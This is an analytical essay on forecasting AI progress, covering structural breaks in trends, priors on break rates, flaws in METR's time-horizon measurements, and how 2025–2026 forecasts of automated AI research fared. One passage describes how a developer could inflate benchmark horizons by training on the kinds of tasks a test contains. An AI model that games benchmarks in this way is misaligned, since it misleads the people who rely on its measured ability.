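Shorter windows and averages help once a break has begun to show in the data, but they do little for a forecast made just before the break. A simulation can allow for future breaks by generating them at random.

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, simulated future breaks in the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. They found six breaks between 1947 and 1997, which divide the record into seven periods, each with its own average, persistence and noise. They used these periods to estimate how long periods last and how much they differ. Their simulation allowed the current period to end at any time and drew the properties of the next one from the estimated distribution.

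The forecasts started at the end of 1997 and covered the following five years. The model's typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to the whole record and 2.00 for one fitted to only the latest five years. Interest rates dropped sharply in 2001. In 2001 and 2002, the actual rate was in the extreme tails of the forecast two-thirds of the time when the model ruled out new breaks, and never when it simulated them.

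This is encouraging, but all the forecasts began from the same date. Interest rates also suit the method because they have moved within a fairly limited range for decades, so a new period will probably resemble an old one. Pesaran and colleagues think the method worked partly because it pulled forecasts toward that past experience. AI progress has no comparable set of past periods to pull forecasts toward.

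The same procedure can be applied to the time horizon. Suppose breaks arrive at random at an average rate of one every two years. The expected number in three years is then 1.5. The chance of no breaks is e^(−1.5), or 22%, so the chance of at least one is 78%. The chance of exactly one break is 33%, of two is 25%, and of three or more is 19%.

Each run draws the dates of any breaks and a new pace after each one. Without a break, the horizon doubles every seven months, or 5.1 times in three years, apart from noise. If a break after ten months shortens the doubling time to four months, the total is 10/7 + 26/4 = 7.9 doublings. If the break instead reduces the pace by the same amount, to one doubling every 28 months, the total is 2.4.

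The extra spread has a simple formula when speed-ups and slowdowns are equally likely. A break at time *t* changes the pace for the remaining τ − *t* months, so early breaks matter most. If ρ is the monthly rate of breaks and *s* is the typical change in pace, the breaks add this to the variance:

ρ × *s*² × τ³/3

Variance from noise grows in proportion to τ, variance from error in the estimated slope in proportion to τ², and variance from future breaks in proportion to τ³. Future breaks therefore contribute little in the first year but are the largest of the three sources by the third year. With ρ = 1/24 and *s* = 0.107, they add 0.28 to a variance of 1.35 after one year, and 7.4 to a variance of 5.7 after three years.

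If the forecaster treats the combined spread as a bell curve, the 80% interval at three years widens from 3.1 doublings either side to 4.6, or from a factor of 8 to a factor of 25. When the pace then jumps immediately to one doubling every four months, as in the first example, the wider intervals do much better:

| Months ahead | Covered without simulated breaks | Covered with simulated breaks |
|---|---|---|
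| 12 | 56% | 61% |
| 24 | 44% | 59% |
| 36 | 37% | 63% |

Coverage is still below 80% because an immediate break is unusually damaging. The formula is also only an approximation, since it would let two slowdowns in a row shrink the horizon, which a real simulation should prevent.

Whether breaks speed up or slow down progress is a separate assumption. If they can do either, the median forecast stays about where it was. If the simulation includes only new methods that permanently speed up progress, the average pace rises with every break and growth becomes superexponential. A forecaster may have good reasons to expect that, but simulating breaks at random times is not evidence for it.

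### Estimating the rate from one or two breaks

We assumed a rate of one break every two years, and AI's short record provides little evidence about the true rate. Tom Davidson studied a similar problem before building the feedback model described earlier. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he asked how likely we should consider the arrival of human-level AI when the only evidence is that decades of research have not yet produced it.

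The classic answer is Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). With one trial a year from 1956 to 2020, that gives 1/66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036. But before any trials, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten, which is implausibly high for such an ambitious project. The result also depends on the unit of time, since monthly trials would raise that 91% to 99%.

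Davidson's remedy is to choose the chance of success on the first trial by looking at comparable cases, such as how long other ambitious research programs took. If that chance is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures it becomes:

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

The number *v* sets how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate, and Davidson usually uses 1. When data are scarce, the result depends largely on that initial estimate. Davidson gives the example of arriving in an unfamiliar country and seeing ten dry days. Someone who began with a 1 in 2 chance of rain each day should now put it at 1 in 12, while someone who began with 1 in 50 should move only to 1 in 60.

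The probability distribution behind this formula also applies when there have been successes. With *v* = 1 and *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance of success on the next trial is (1 + *s*)/(*N* + *n*). The table shows the resulting chance of at least one more break in the time-horizon trend within three years, based on the seven years from 2019 to 2025. Each year counts as a trial, and a break counts as a success.

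| Initial chance of a break in a year | If there was one break in seven years | If there were two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 49% | 66% |
| 1 in 4 | 42% | 58% |
| 1 in 10 | 30% | 42% |

The answers range from 30% to 66%, all below the 78% in the worked example. Forecasters can disagree about how many breaks to count because they disagree about whether reasoning models were a break or an ordinary step. Someone who counts every new method that noticeably helped would get a higher rate of breaks, but would then have to simulate smaller ones.

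Davidson acknowledges that such choices are highly subjective and that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic. He also tried counting trials by research effort or computation instead of years, which raised his estimates by a factor of two to four because both were growing fast. Similarly, if breaks come from research and companies are doing more of it each year, a break rate per calendar year will be too low.

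The size of future breaks is even less certain than their rate, and it affects the forecast more. Doubling the rate doubles the variance that breaks add, but doubling their size quadruples it. In the example, breaks twice as large would widen the three-year interval to about 7.6 doublings either side, a factor of roughly 200. One past break gives only one measurement of size, which can't show how much sizes vary. The next break may also have a different cause, such as a chip shortage or the automation of research, so the last one's size may be a poor guide.

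These objections apply to any break rate and size the forecaster chooses, including the rate of zero that a simulation without breaks assumes. Zero is hard to defend for a series that may already have had a break. But the simulated range mainly reflects the forecaster's own judgment about breaks, so it's best to publish the assumed break rate and size alongside the forecast dates.

### Noticing a break sooner

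If nobody can say how often breaks happen, forecasters might do better to look for signs that one is coming or has begun. The time-horizon data alone would reveal a break slowly. In the example, the average of *k* monthly changes has a standard error of 0.3/√*k*. Even if the forecaster knew the old slope exactly, it would take about 31 months for the change in slope of 0.107 to be twice that error. By then, forecasts from the old trend would be too low by a factor of ten.

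Combining many benchmarks may help. Ho and colleagues tested a method for doing this on simulated data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, and it usually detected the change within two to three months. They simulated progress as a bent line rather than a random walk, so surprises did not accumulate as they do in the example. The method raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. If one period in ten contained a real break and the method caught every break, more than three-quarters of its alarms would still be false. Ho and colleagues recommend using it only to flag changes for further investigation.

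That investigation could start with the inputs to research. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests that if growth in computation for training or experiments changed when progress did, the extra computation could explain the break. Faster gains on benchmarks of AI research would instead support the idea that AI was speeding up its own development. The cause affects the forecast because a boost from computation should last only as long as companies can keep adding more, whereas help from AI should grow as the models improve.

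A more ambitious proposal is to look for warning signs before the break. The blogger mattrunchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, recommends a model that the physicist Didier Sornette developed for financial bubbles. Applied to the time horizon *H*, it would be:

log *H* = *A* + (*t*ᶜ − *t*)ᵐ × [*B* + *D* cos(ω log(*t*ᶜ − *t*) − φ)]

Here *t* is the current date, *t*ᶜ is the predicted date of the break, and the other letters are constants to fit. The cosine produces pauses and spurts that come closer together as *t*ᶜ approaches. In markets, Sornette attributes them to traders who alternate between imitating and anticipating each other. mattrunchey suggests that AI companies might behave similarly, racing to release models and then pausing to raise money and train new ones.

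The model's appeal is that it can be proved wrong before the predicted date. If the fitted exponent *m* is not between 0 and 1, or the pauses and spurts don't appear, the forecaster must give up the claim that a break is approaching. But the equation has seven constants, and mattrunchey concedes that METR's series is too short to estimate them. The comparison between AI companies and traders is also speculative, so for now the model is a research idea that isn't ready to be used to warn of a break.

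Simpler warning signs may be more useful, but the best ones are often secret. In the worked example, the old trend would fall one doubling behind in the ten months between OpenAI's reported reasoning prototype and o1-preview. An outsider who had heard about the prototype could have raised the simulation's probability of a break, but would still have had to guess how much the method would help.

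## Whether the measure stays comparable over time

A forecast date can be wrong even if AI improves at the expected pace, because evaluators keep changing how they measure progress. They drop faulty tasks, add harder ones and correct their calculations. After such a change, a ten-hour time horizon may not represent the same ability as before.

### Seven usable data points

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to forecast capability milestones but found that the public data could not support a forecast without strong extra assumptions. Costa collected records of 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and wanted to relate each system's METR time horizon to its training computation, but only seven systems had both figures.

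METR had measured 26 of the systems, all of them closed models, which companies sell access to without releasing. Estimates of training computation existed for all 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, but for only 8 of the 27 closed models and none of those from 2026. The gaps depend on company policy and release date, so a forecaster can't treat the seven systems with both figures as a random sample. The AI Futures Model avoids the problem by estimating the growth of effective compute over time instead of using a figure for each model, but that growth is also uncertain.

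Costa also found that 52 of 71 quantitative results (73%) were METR time horizons. A flaw in METR's tasks or human timings could affect all 52, so they can't confirm one another. The share is this high partly because Costa chose the sample to relate computation to capability. A collection built around the Epoch Capabilities Index would probably have had more varied sources.

### Joining two versions of a test

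When METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, it published horizons on both sets for seven models. Costa used seven such pairs to estimate how one scale converts into the other:

log₂(new horizon) = *a* + 1.206 × log₂(old horizon)

With a slope of 1.206, each doubling of the horizon on the old tasks corresponds to 1.206 doublings on the new ones, so a steady doubling time of 196 days becomes about 162 days. If the slope were 1, switching to the new tasks would change every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged.

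If a forecaster splices the two versions, using old values for early models and new values for later ones, progress will seem to speed up by about 21% at the join even if the real pace never changed. METR made such a spliced series because it had not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks. The long-run doubling time stayed the same, but the trend since 2023, which matters most to anyone looking for a recent acceleration, became steeper.

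In the first worked example, a working-month horizon was 7.4 doublings away in March 2025. Those doublings take about 48 months at 196 days each and 40 months at 162, so the change of tasks alone brings the date forward by eight months. Costa's 95% interval for the slope is 1.021 to 1.390, so the shift could be anywhere from one to 13 months.

Seven models are too few to narrow the uncertainty about the slope much. Two of METR's seven are versions of GPT-4, with horizons of a few minutes, and the other five are from 2025, with horizons between one and about five hours. In METR's January figures, the slope is about 1.26 across all seven models but only 1.03 across the five newer ones, so nearly all of the stretching comes from the two old models. (Costa's figure is probably lower than 1.26 because METR corrected its fitting method in March.) Costa calculates that seven models are enough to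 reliably detect a slope other than 1 only if it differs from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models, but even that difference would move the date in the example by four months.

Evaluators can't easily add more models later, because companies retire them. Partly for this reason, METR remeasured only 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks. Some of the differences are noise from running the tests again. METR had also moved to new testing software at the same time. When it reran the old tasks on that software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while GPT-4o's fell from 9 minutes to 6.

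Whether a new version stretches the scale can depend on the units. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 in percentage points but 0.98, or almost no stretching, in log odds of a correct answer. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that all measures of AI ability share this problem. To say that progress is speeding up, we need a scale on which each extra point is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming, and Lewis thinks no such scale exists for AI. This is a serious problem for forecasts that rely on the shape of the curve, because a line that is straight on one scale can bend upward on another.

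### Models near the top of the scale

METR can measure a model accurately only if the model fails a fair number of the tasks. By early 2026 the best models were failing few of them. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate had a wide interval, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and no task took people more than 30 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate, which was then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20.

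In a March note, METR (2026) tried other reasonable ways to calculate the same figure:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

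Oddly, the model has a better record in the second row but a shorter horizon. This can happen because METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. A few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. The effect of the public tasks came almost entirely from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

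The correction for task lengths is the most uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. It had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. With errors this large, some tasks rank among the longest only because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate this effect, METR added increasing amounts of artificial noise to the lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. It couldn't rule out any correction from 0 to 60%.

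METR found that this error had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so it distorts the trend as well as the latest value. The horizon rose from three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is a doubling every three months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 is 7 hours 38 minutes, the doubling time is about 4.5 months. The error matters much less over a longer period. If the trend is measured from GPT-4's four minutes in March 2023, the same correction raises the doubling time only from 4.7 months to 5.1.

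One way around the ceiling is to require a higher success rate. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks are too easy only if 50% success is enough, and that they leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He is right about the ceiling, but failures on very short tasks push the 80% horizon down, and METR's alternative curves raised it by up to 100% for recent models. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could change the result.

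### Harder tasks

METR's other option was to write harder tasks, and its November 2026 report used some that were much longer or more open-ended. According to Newsroom America, METR estimated how long the longer ones would take people. The longer tasks raise the measure's ceiling, but their lengths are likely to be less certain. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. At that rate, three attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost $720,000, and METR would have to find programmers who could take a month off from their jobs. Estimating is much cheaper, but METR's own analysis found estimates noisier than timed attempts.

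Even an accurate human time stops being a good measure of difficulty once AI does better work on the task than the people METR timed. For the open-ended tasks, people have to judge the results, and if their standards rise as AI improves, scores from different years won't be comparable.

The new tasks are also another version of the test, so joining them to the old series requires a new conversion. That conversion has to be based on models that can complete some of the new tasks but still fail some of the old ones, and few models do both.

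### From test tasks to real work

Even a stable test can be a poor guide to ordinary work. Witkin argues that METR's most important chart was a little-noticed one showing that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He also objects to how METR timed people. There were only about three successful timings per task, most of the participants came from METR employees' professional networks, and they were paid by the hour, which rewards working slowly. METR also paid bonuses for finishing quickly, so it is unclear whether the pay made the times too long or too short.

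Some of the tasks may have been in the models' training data. Witkin checked 35 task families and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks. METR later recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks it counted as public. Most 50% horizons changed by less than 10%, which suggests that memorized answers were not driving the trend, though the horizon for Opus 4.6 changed much more.

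Naam compared the benchmark with data on how companies use AI. He estimates 80% horizons of 16 minutes for research tasks at OpenAI and 9 minutes for those at Google. The benchmark trend implies horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Naam estimated those benchmark figures by converting scores on a capability index into time horizons at five points per doubling, rather than measuring them directly. Part of the gap also comes from how well the people doing the work know the code. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew it. If the same ratio applied at OpenAI, it would reduce the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam accepts that such a difference exists but thinks the full gap is too large for it to explain.

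Agents also struggle with longer, less structured projects. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a test in which agents were given the main questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors reviewed the agents' submissions and rejected both. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day and left more than half of one budget unspent. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, but this work is much closer than METR's tasks to what an automated researcher would have to do.

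### When a biased measure still has the right slope

These criticisms are mostly about the level of AI ability, while a forecast depends heavily on how fast that ability grows. If the tests overstate every model's horizon by a factor of 32, every milestone arrives five doublings later than forecast, but the growth rate is unaffected. The delay is 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months and almost three years if it doubles every seven.

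Some evidence supports this defense. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, at very different levels. *WeirdML Time Horizons* describes another series, which uses AI estimates of how long tasks would take a researcher working without AI. A single curve fits that series well from June 2023 to February 2026. Most of Witkin's objections to the timings also concern the level, since slow contractors lengthen every model's horizon. Their slowness would affect the slope only if it exaggerated the times for long tasks more than for short ones.

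The defense fails if the gap between tests and real work changes. The measured pace is the true pace plus the rate at which the gap grows. If horizons on the tests double three times a year (every four months) and the gap grows by one doubling a year, real ability doubles only twice a year (every six months). A milestone five doublings away would then take 30 months instead of 20, on top of any delay from the existing gap.

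Companies could widen the gap by training on the kinds of work that appear in tests. According to the blog post *How to game the METR plot*, METR's original set had only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company could lengthen its model's horizon by training it on such contests. The company might do this without intending to cheat, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can check, and those are also the easiest to put in a test.

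Naam's most damaging claim is therefore about the gap's growth rather than its size. His evidence is the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October 2026. But usage data are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI changed its method between its September and November reports, and its researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

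The overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. If a fifth of all tasks shifted from infrastructure to communication, the overall rate would rise by about five points without any improvement in the agents. A few months of such data from one company can't show that the gap is growing, but they are a good reason to stop assuming it is constant.

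### Measurement error as an input

A simulation can treat these doubts as random inputs, separate from the pace of progress. Suppose the milestone is an AI that succeeds half the time at real jobs lasting a month, and the forecast starts from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In each run, the wait is:

doubling time × log₂(threshold / starting horizon)

The doubling time has an 80% interval of four to seven months, as in the first worked example. The starting horizon is lognormal, with a median of 12 hours and a spread that matches the width of METR's interval. The threshold is the horizon on METR's tasks that corresponds to a month of real work. It is 167 hours if the tests match real work, and about 5,500 hours if they overstate real-world horizons by Naam's factor of 33. Taking these as the ends of an 80% interval gives a median threshold of about 960 hours, which is 6.3 doublings from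 the median starting horizon.

| Inputs that vary | 80% interval (months after February 2026) | Width (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 25 to 44 | 19 |
| Doubling time and starting horizon | 23 to 46 | 23 |
| Doubling time, starting horizon and threshold | 17 to 53 | 36 |

The median is about 33 months, or November 2028, in every row. Uncertainty about the starting horizon adds little to the range, even though METR's interval covers a factor of 13, while uncertainty about the threshold widens it by more than half. A forecaster who used 167 hours would get a median of 20 months, or October 2027, and could not tell from the simulation that the date depended on the tests matching real work.

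The table treats the inputs as independent, which understates the risk of a late date. If METR overestimated the lengths of its longest tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon is shorter than measured and recent progress was slower, and both make the milestone later. A better simulation would draw a new set of task lengths in each run and recalculate every model's horizon and the doubling time from them. METR gives the error distributions for this, in which the natural logarithm of the error has a standard deviation of 0.78/√*n* for a task with *n* successful human timings and 1.05 for a task with only an estimate. Since the recorded lengths already contain one round of error, the simulation would also have to correct for the upward bias, or the extra noise would make the strongest models look even better.

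If the series combines two versions of a test, the slope that links them also needs a distribution. Costa recommends that forecasters state the version and conversion they used, and test the whole method again after the measure changes. More models and better timings would reduce the uncertainty in most of these inputs. Reducing the uncertainty in the threshold requires giving the same agents both the test tasks and real projects, and repeating the comparison with each new generation of models.

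## How the forecasts of 2025 and 2026 fared

By December 2026 nobody had built a superhuman coder, an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for these milestones are therefore unresolved, and its record so far consists mostly of revisions, which don't show whether the new dates are right. A few shorter-range predictions, including METR's trend line, can now be checked.

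### Six forecasts in nineteen months

The milestone changes twice in this table, so dates in different rows aren't always comparable.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland: 2030 overall, December 2028 in his main model | – |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | Time-horizon model: 13 months later than before | Changed model |
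| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: early 2032 | Changed model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 | New data and changed inputs |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Lifland: January 2030 | Mostly new methods |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Both: 2027 | New data from one company |

From the start, the *AI 2027* scenario had earlier dates than the forecast behind it. According to a comment from the group's side in the discussion thread *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, the scenario was faster than the members' medians but close to most of their modes, or single most likely dates, which were around 2027 or 2028. A story will run early, according to a reply, if its writers pick the most likely next event at every step. Suppose AI has to cross six gaps, each with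 a median of 6 months and an 80% interval of 2 to 18 months. The most likely length of each gap is just under 3 months, so a story that uses this length every time takes about 17 months. But the most likely total for six independent gaps is more than three years, because a few will probably be long.

The May 2025 revision, Lifland's correction to the model's treatment of research effort, used no new measurements of AI.

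The December 2025 model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese technology editor 一色 gives the new model's headline dates as May 2031 for an Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, and attributes the delay to shortages of power, data centers and chips. AI progress had not slowed down, and the group itself attributes about two years of the delay to a lower estimate of how much AI helps with research early on.

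Four months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates about a year and a half earlier, partly because new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

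We can estimate how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered if we ignore superexponential growth and AI's help with research. Ten doublings take 15 months less at the new rate. That rate came from data, but it changed partly because the group had switched to METR's expanded task set, on which the recent trend is steeper. Cutting the required horizon to a third, which was a judgment about a single model, removes 1.6 doublings, or about six more months.

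The August revision added coding uplift and revenue as ways to set the Automated Coder's level and changed the dates only slightly. Kokotajlo's published 80% interval for the arrival of an Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### Grading the scenario

The group has also checked AI 2027 against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that the quantities the scenario had predicted were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the period from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The 65% figure is a mean over categories of predictions, and a mean over individual predictions gives 75%. With more data, they raised the main estimate to about 75% in July, and in August they put it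 at 70% to 90%.

Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data center construction. The group estimated that coding uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. The group replied that the leading companies' revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since exceeded it.

In February, the scenario looked far too fast when judged by uplift, meaning how much AI was speeding up research. In November, the group concluded that this speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. The assessment changed partly because of better information, since the new estimate came from inside an AI company.

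### METR's study of Anthropic

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and METR published their findings on November 5. They wanted to know whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up came from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's description of the evidence, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computation, staffing and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews.

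The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment, which it held with less certainty, was that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

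Outsiders could hardly have made this measurement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. In its Haiku 5.5 documentation, Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. thezvi notes that, on public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace.

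METR was confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in training computation. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. This attribution is less certain than the measured speed-up, because ruling out computation leaves other possible causes, such as more researchers or an unusually good run of ideas. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because staff had answered with little thought and because gains in individual productivity don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

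If Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, as METR thinks possible, a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. The index also favors tasks that are easy to check. But METR might have underestimated the speed-up if some growth rates were still rising.

Readers can't examine most of this evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that its team disagreed about the evidence and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal (uncutnews.ch, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report).

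ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the redactions. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

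METR also depends on the companies it studies for access. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment from them but accepts free use of their models. METR still contradicted Anthropic, concluding that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

### A break the model allowed for

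Reasoning models came from a new training method that no simulation built on the earlier trend included. AI's help with research is a different kind of break from the trend, because the AI Futures Model simulates it in every run but gave a very low probability to a large effect this early.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's results to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. That figure is roughly 1 plus 80% of a 0.9 increase, or 1.72. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%.

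Speeding up all progress 1.7-fold requires much more than a 1.7-fold increase in what each employee gets done, because progress also depends on computing power. In the April 2025 model, half of progress came from computing power, so algorithmic research would have to run 2.4 times as fast to give an overall speed-up of 1.7. There had been some warning in a July analysis by Thomas Kwa, included in METR's *Notes*. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, and argued that coding agents alone had plausibly more than doubled what individual researchers could do.

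Experts who don't rely on the model were also surprised. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

An outcome with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25, so the speed-up doesn't prove that the model was wrong. But it should make a rival model more credible if the speed-up was more likely under that model. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident in a model that put the chance of the speed-up at 4%, and 10% confident in another that put it at 40%. After the speed-up, the forecaster's confidence in the first model should fall to 47%.

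### Keeping only the runs that match

With no alternative model ready, Lifland and colleagues kept the existing model and its input distributions, discarded the simulated runs that didn't show a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026, and took the arrival dates from the rest. If the model is correct, this is a valid way to learn from new data, because combinations of inputs that predict the observation well are kept more often than those that don't.

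The median for a Superhuman AI Researcher among the surviving runs was February 2027, only three months away. The group compared it with several simpler calculations:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, runs matching the November speed-up | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per point of capability index, extended | July or December 2027 |
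| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation, extended | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple feedback model | Some time in 2027 |
| Staff-reported labor uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The research-taste method gives July or September depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI can keep accelerating progress through better software alone.

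The forecasters' own medians moved nearly as far. In August Kokotajlo had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes Lifland as saying his median had moved from about 2030 to 2027. All the authors now thought the milestone would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. thezvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

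Filtering leaves few runs. Of 10,000 runs from Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 400 would reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November, and even fewer would be close to that value. The forecasters can easily get more by running the model more times. Even 40 remaining runs would give the median date to within a month or two if their dates typically differed by six months.

A more serious problem is that the surviving runs all come from a tail of the distribution that nobody had much reason to get right. Suppose 300 of 10,000 runs reach the required speed-up because AI has unusually good research taste, and these reach the milestone in early 2027. Another 30 reach the speed-up because automated coding helps more than expected, and these reach the milestone in 2029. The median of the surviving runs is then early 2027. If the forecaster had made the coding route ten times as likely, less than 3% of the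 original runs would have changed, so the original forecast would have looked almost the same. But about half of the surviving runs would reach the milestone in 2029.

In the model's median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. METR heard at Anthropic that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and had so far done little fully autonomous work. That doesn't rule out good taste, but it suggests that the speed-up may have come about differently than in the surviving runs. If so, the dates from those runs may be too early.

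Lifland and colleagues then added a second filter, which required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, and the arrival dates moved later. The runs that passed the first filter typically had a smaller speed-up in May and a steeper rise since. The second filter made the forecast more realistic, but it left fewer runs and made the result depend on another uncertain estimate.

The forecasters looked for faults in the model, including wrong inputs and missing mechanisms, but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler methods are a partial check, since most don't depend on the tail of the simulation. They are less independent than they appear in the table, because nearly all of them use data from Anthropic. If METR or Anthropic has overestimated the speed-up, most of the dates in the table are too early. Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, told readers that the debate needs far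 more and better concrete evidence.

### METR's trend against the outcome

METR's long-run trend makes a prediction that we can check. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* put the doubling time at about seven months. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the 50% time horizon should have doubled 2.9 times by November 2026, reaching about 7 hours. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Here is what other assumptions from early 2025 imply over the same 20 months, without any help from AI:

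| Assumption | Doublings | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend, 7 months | 2.9 | 7 hours |
| AI 2027's exponential curve, 4.5 months | 4.4 | 22 hours |
| METR's possible 2024 trend, 4 months | 5.0 | 32 hours |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve | 5.6 | 48 hours |
| Reported by METR | 4.8 | Up to 27 hours |

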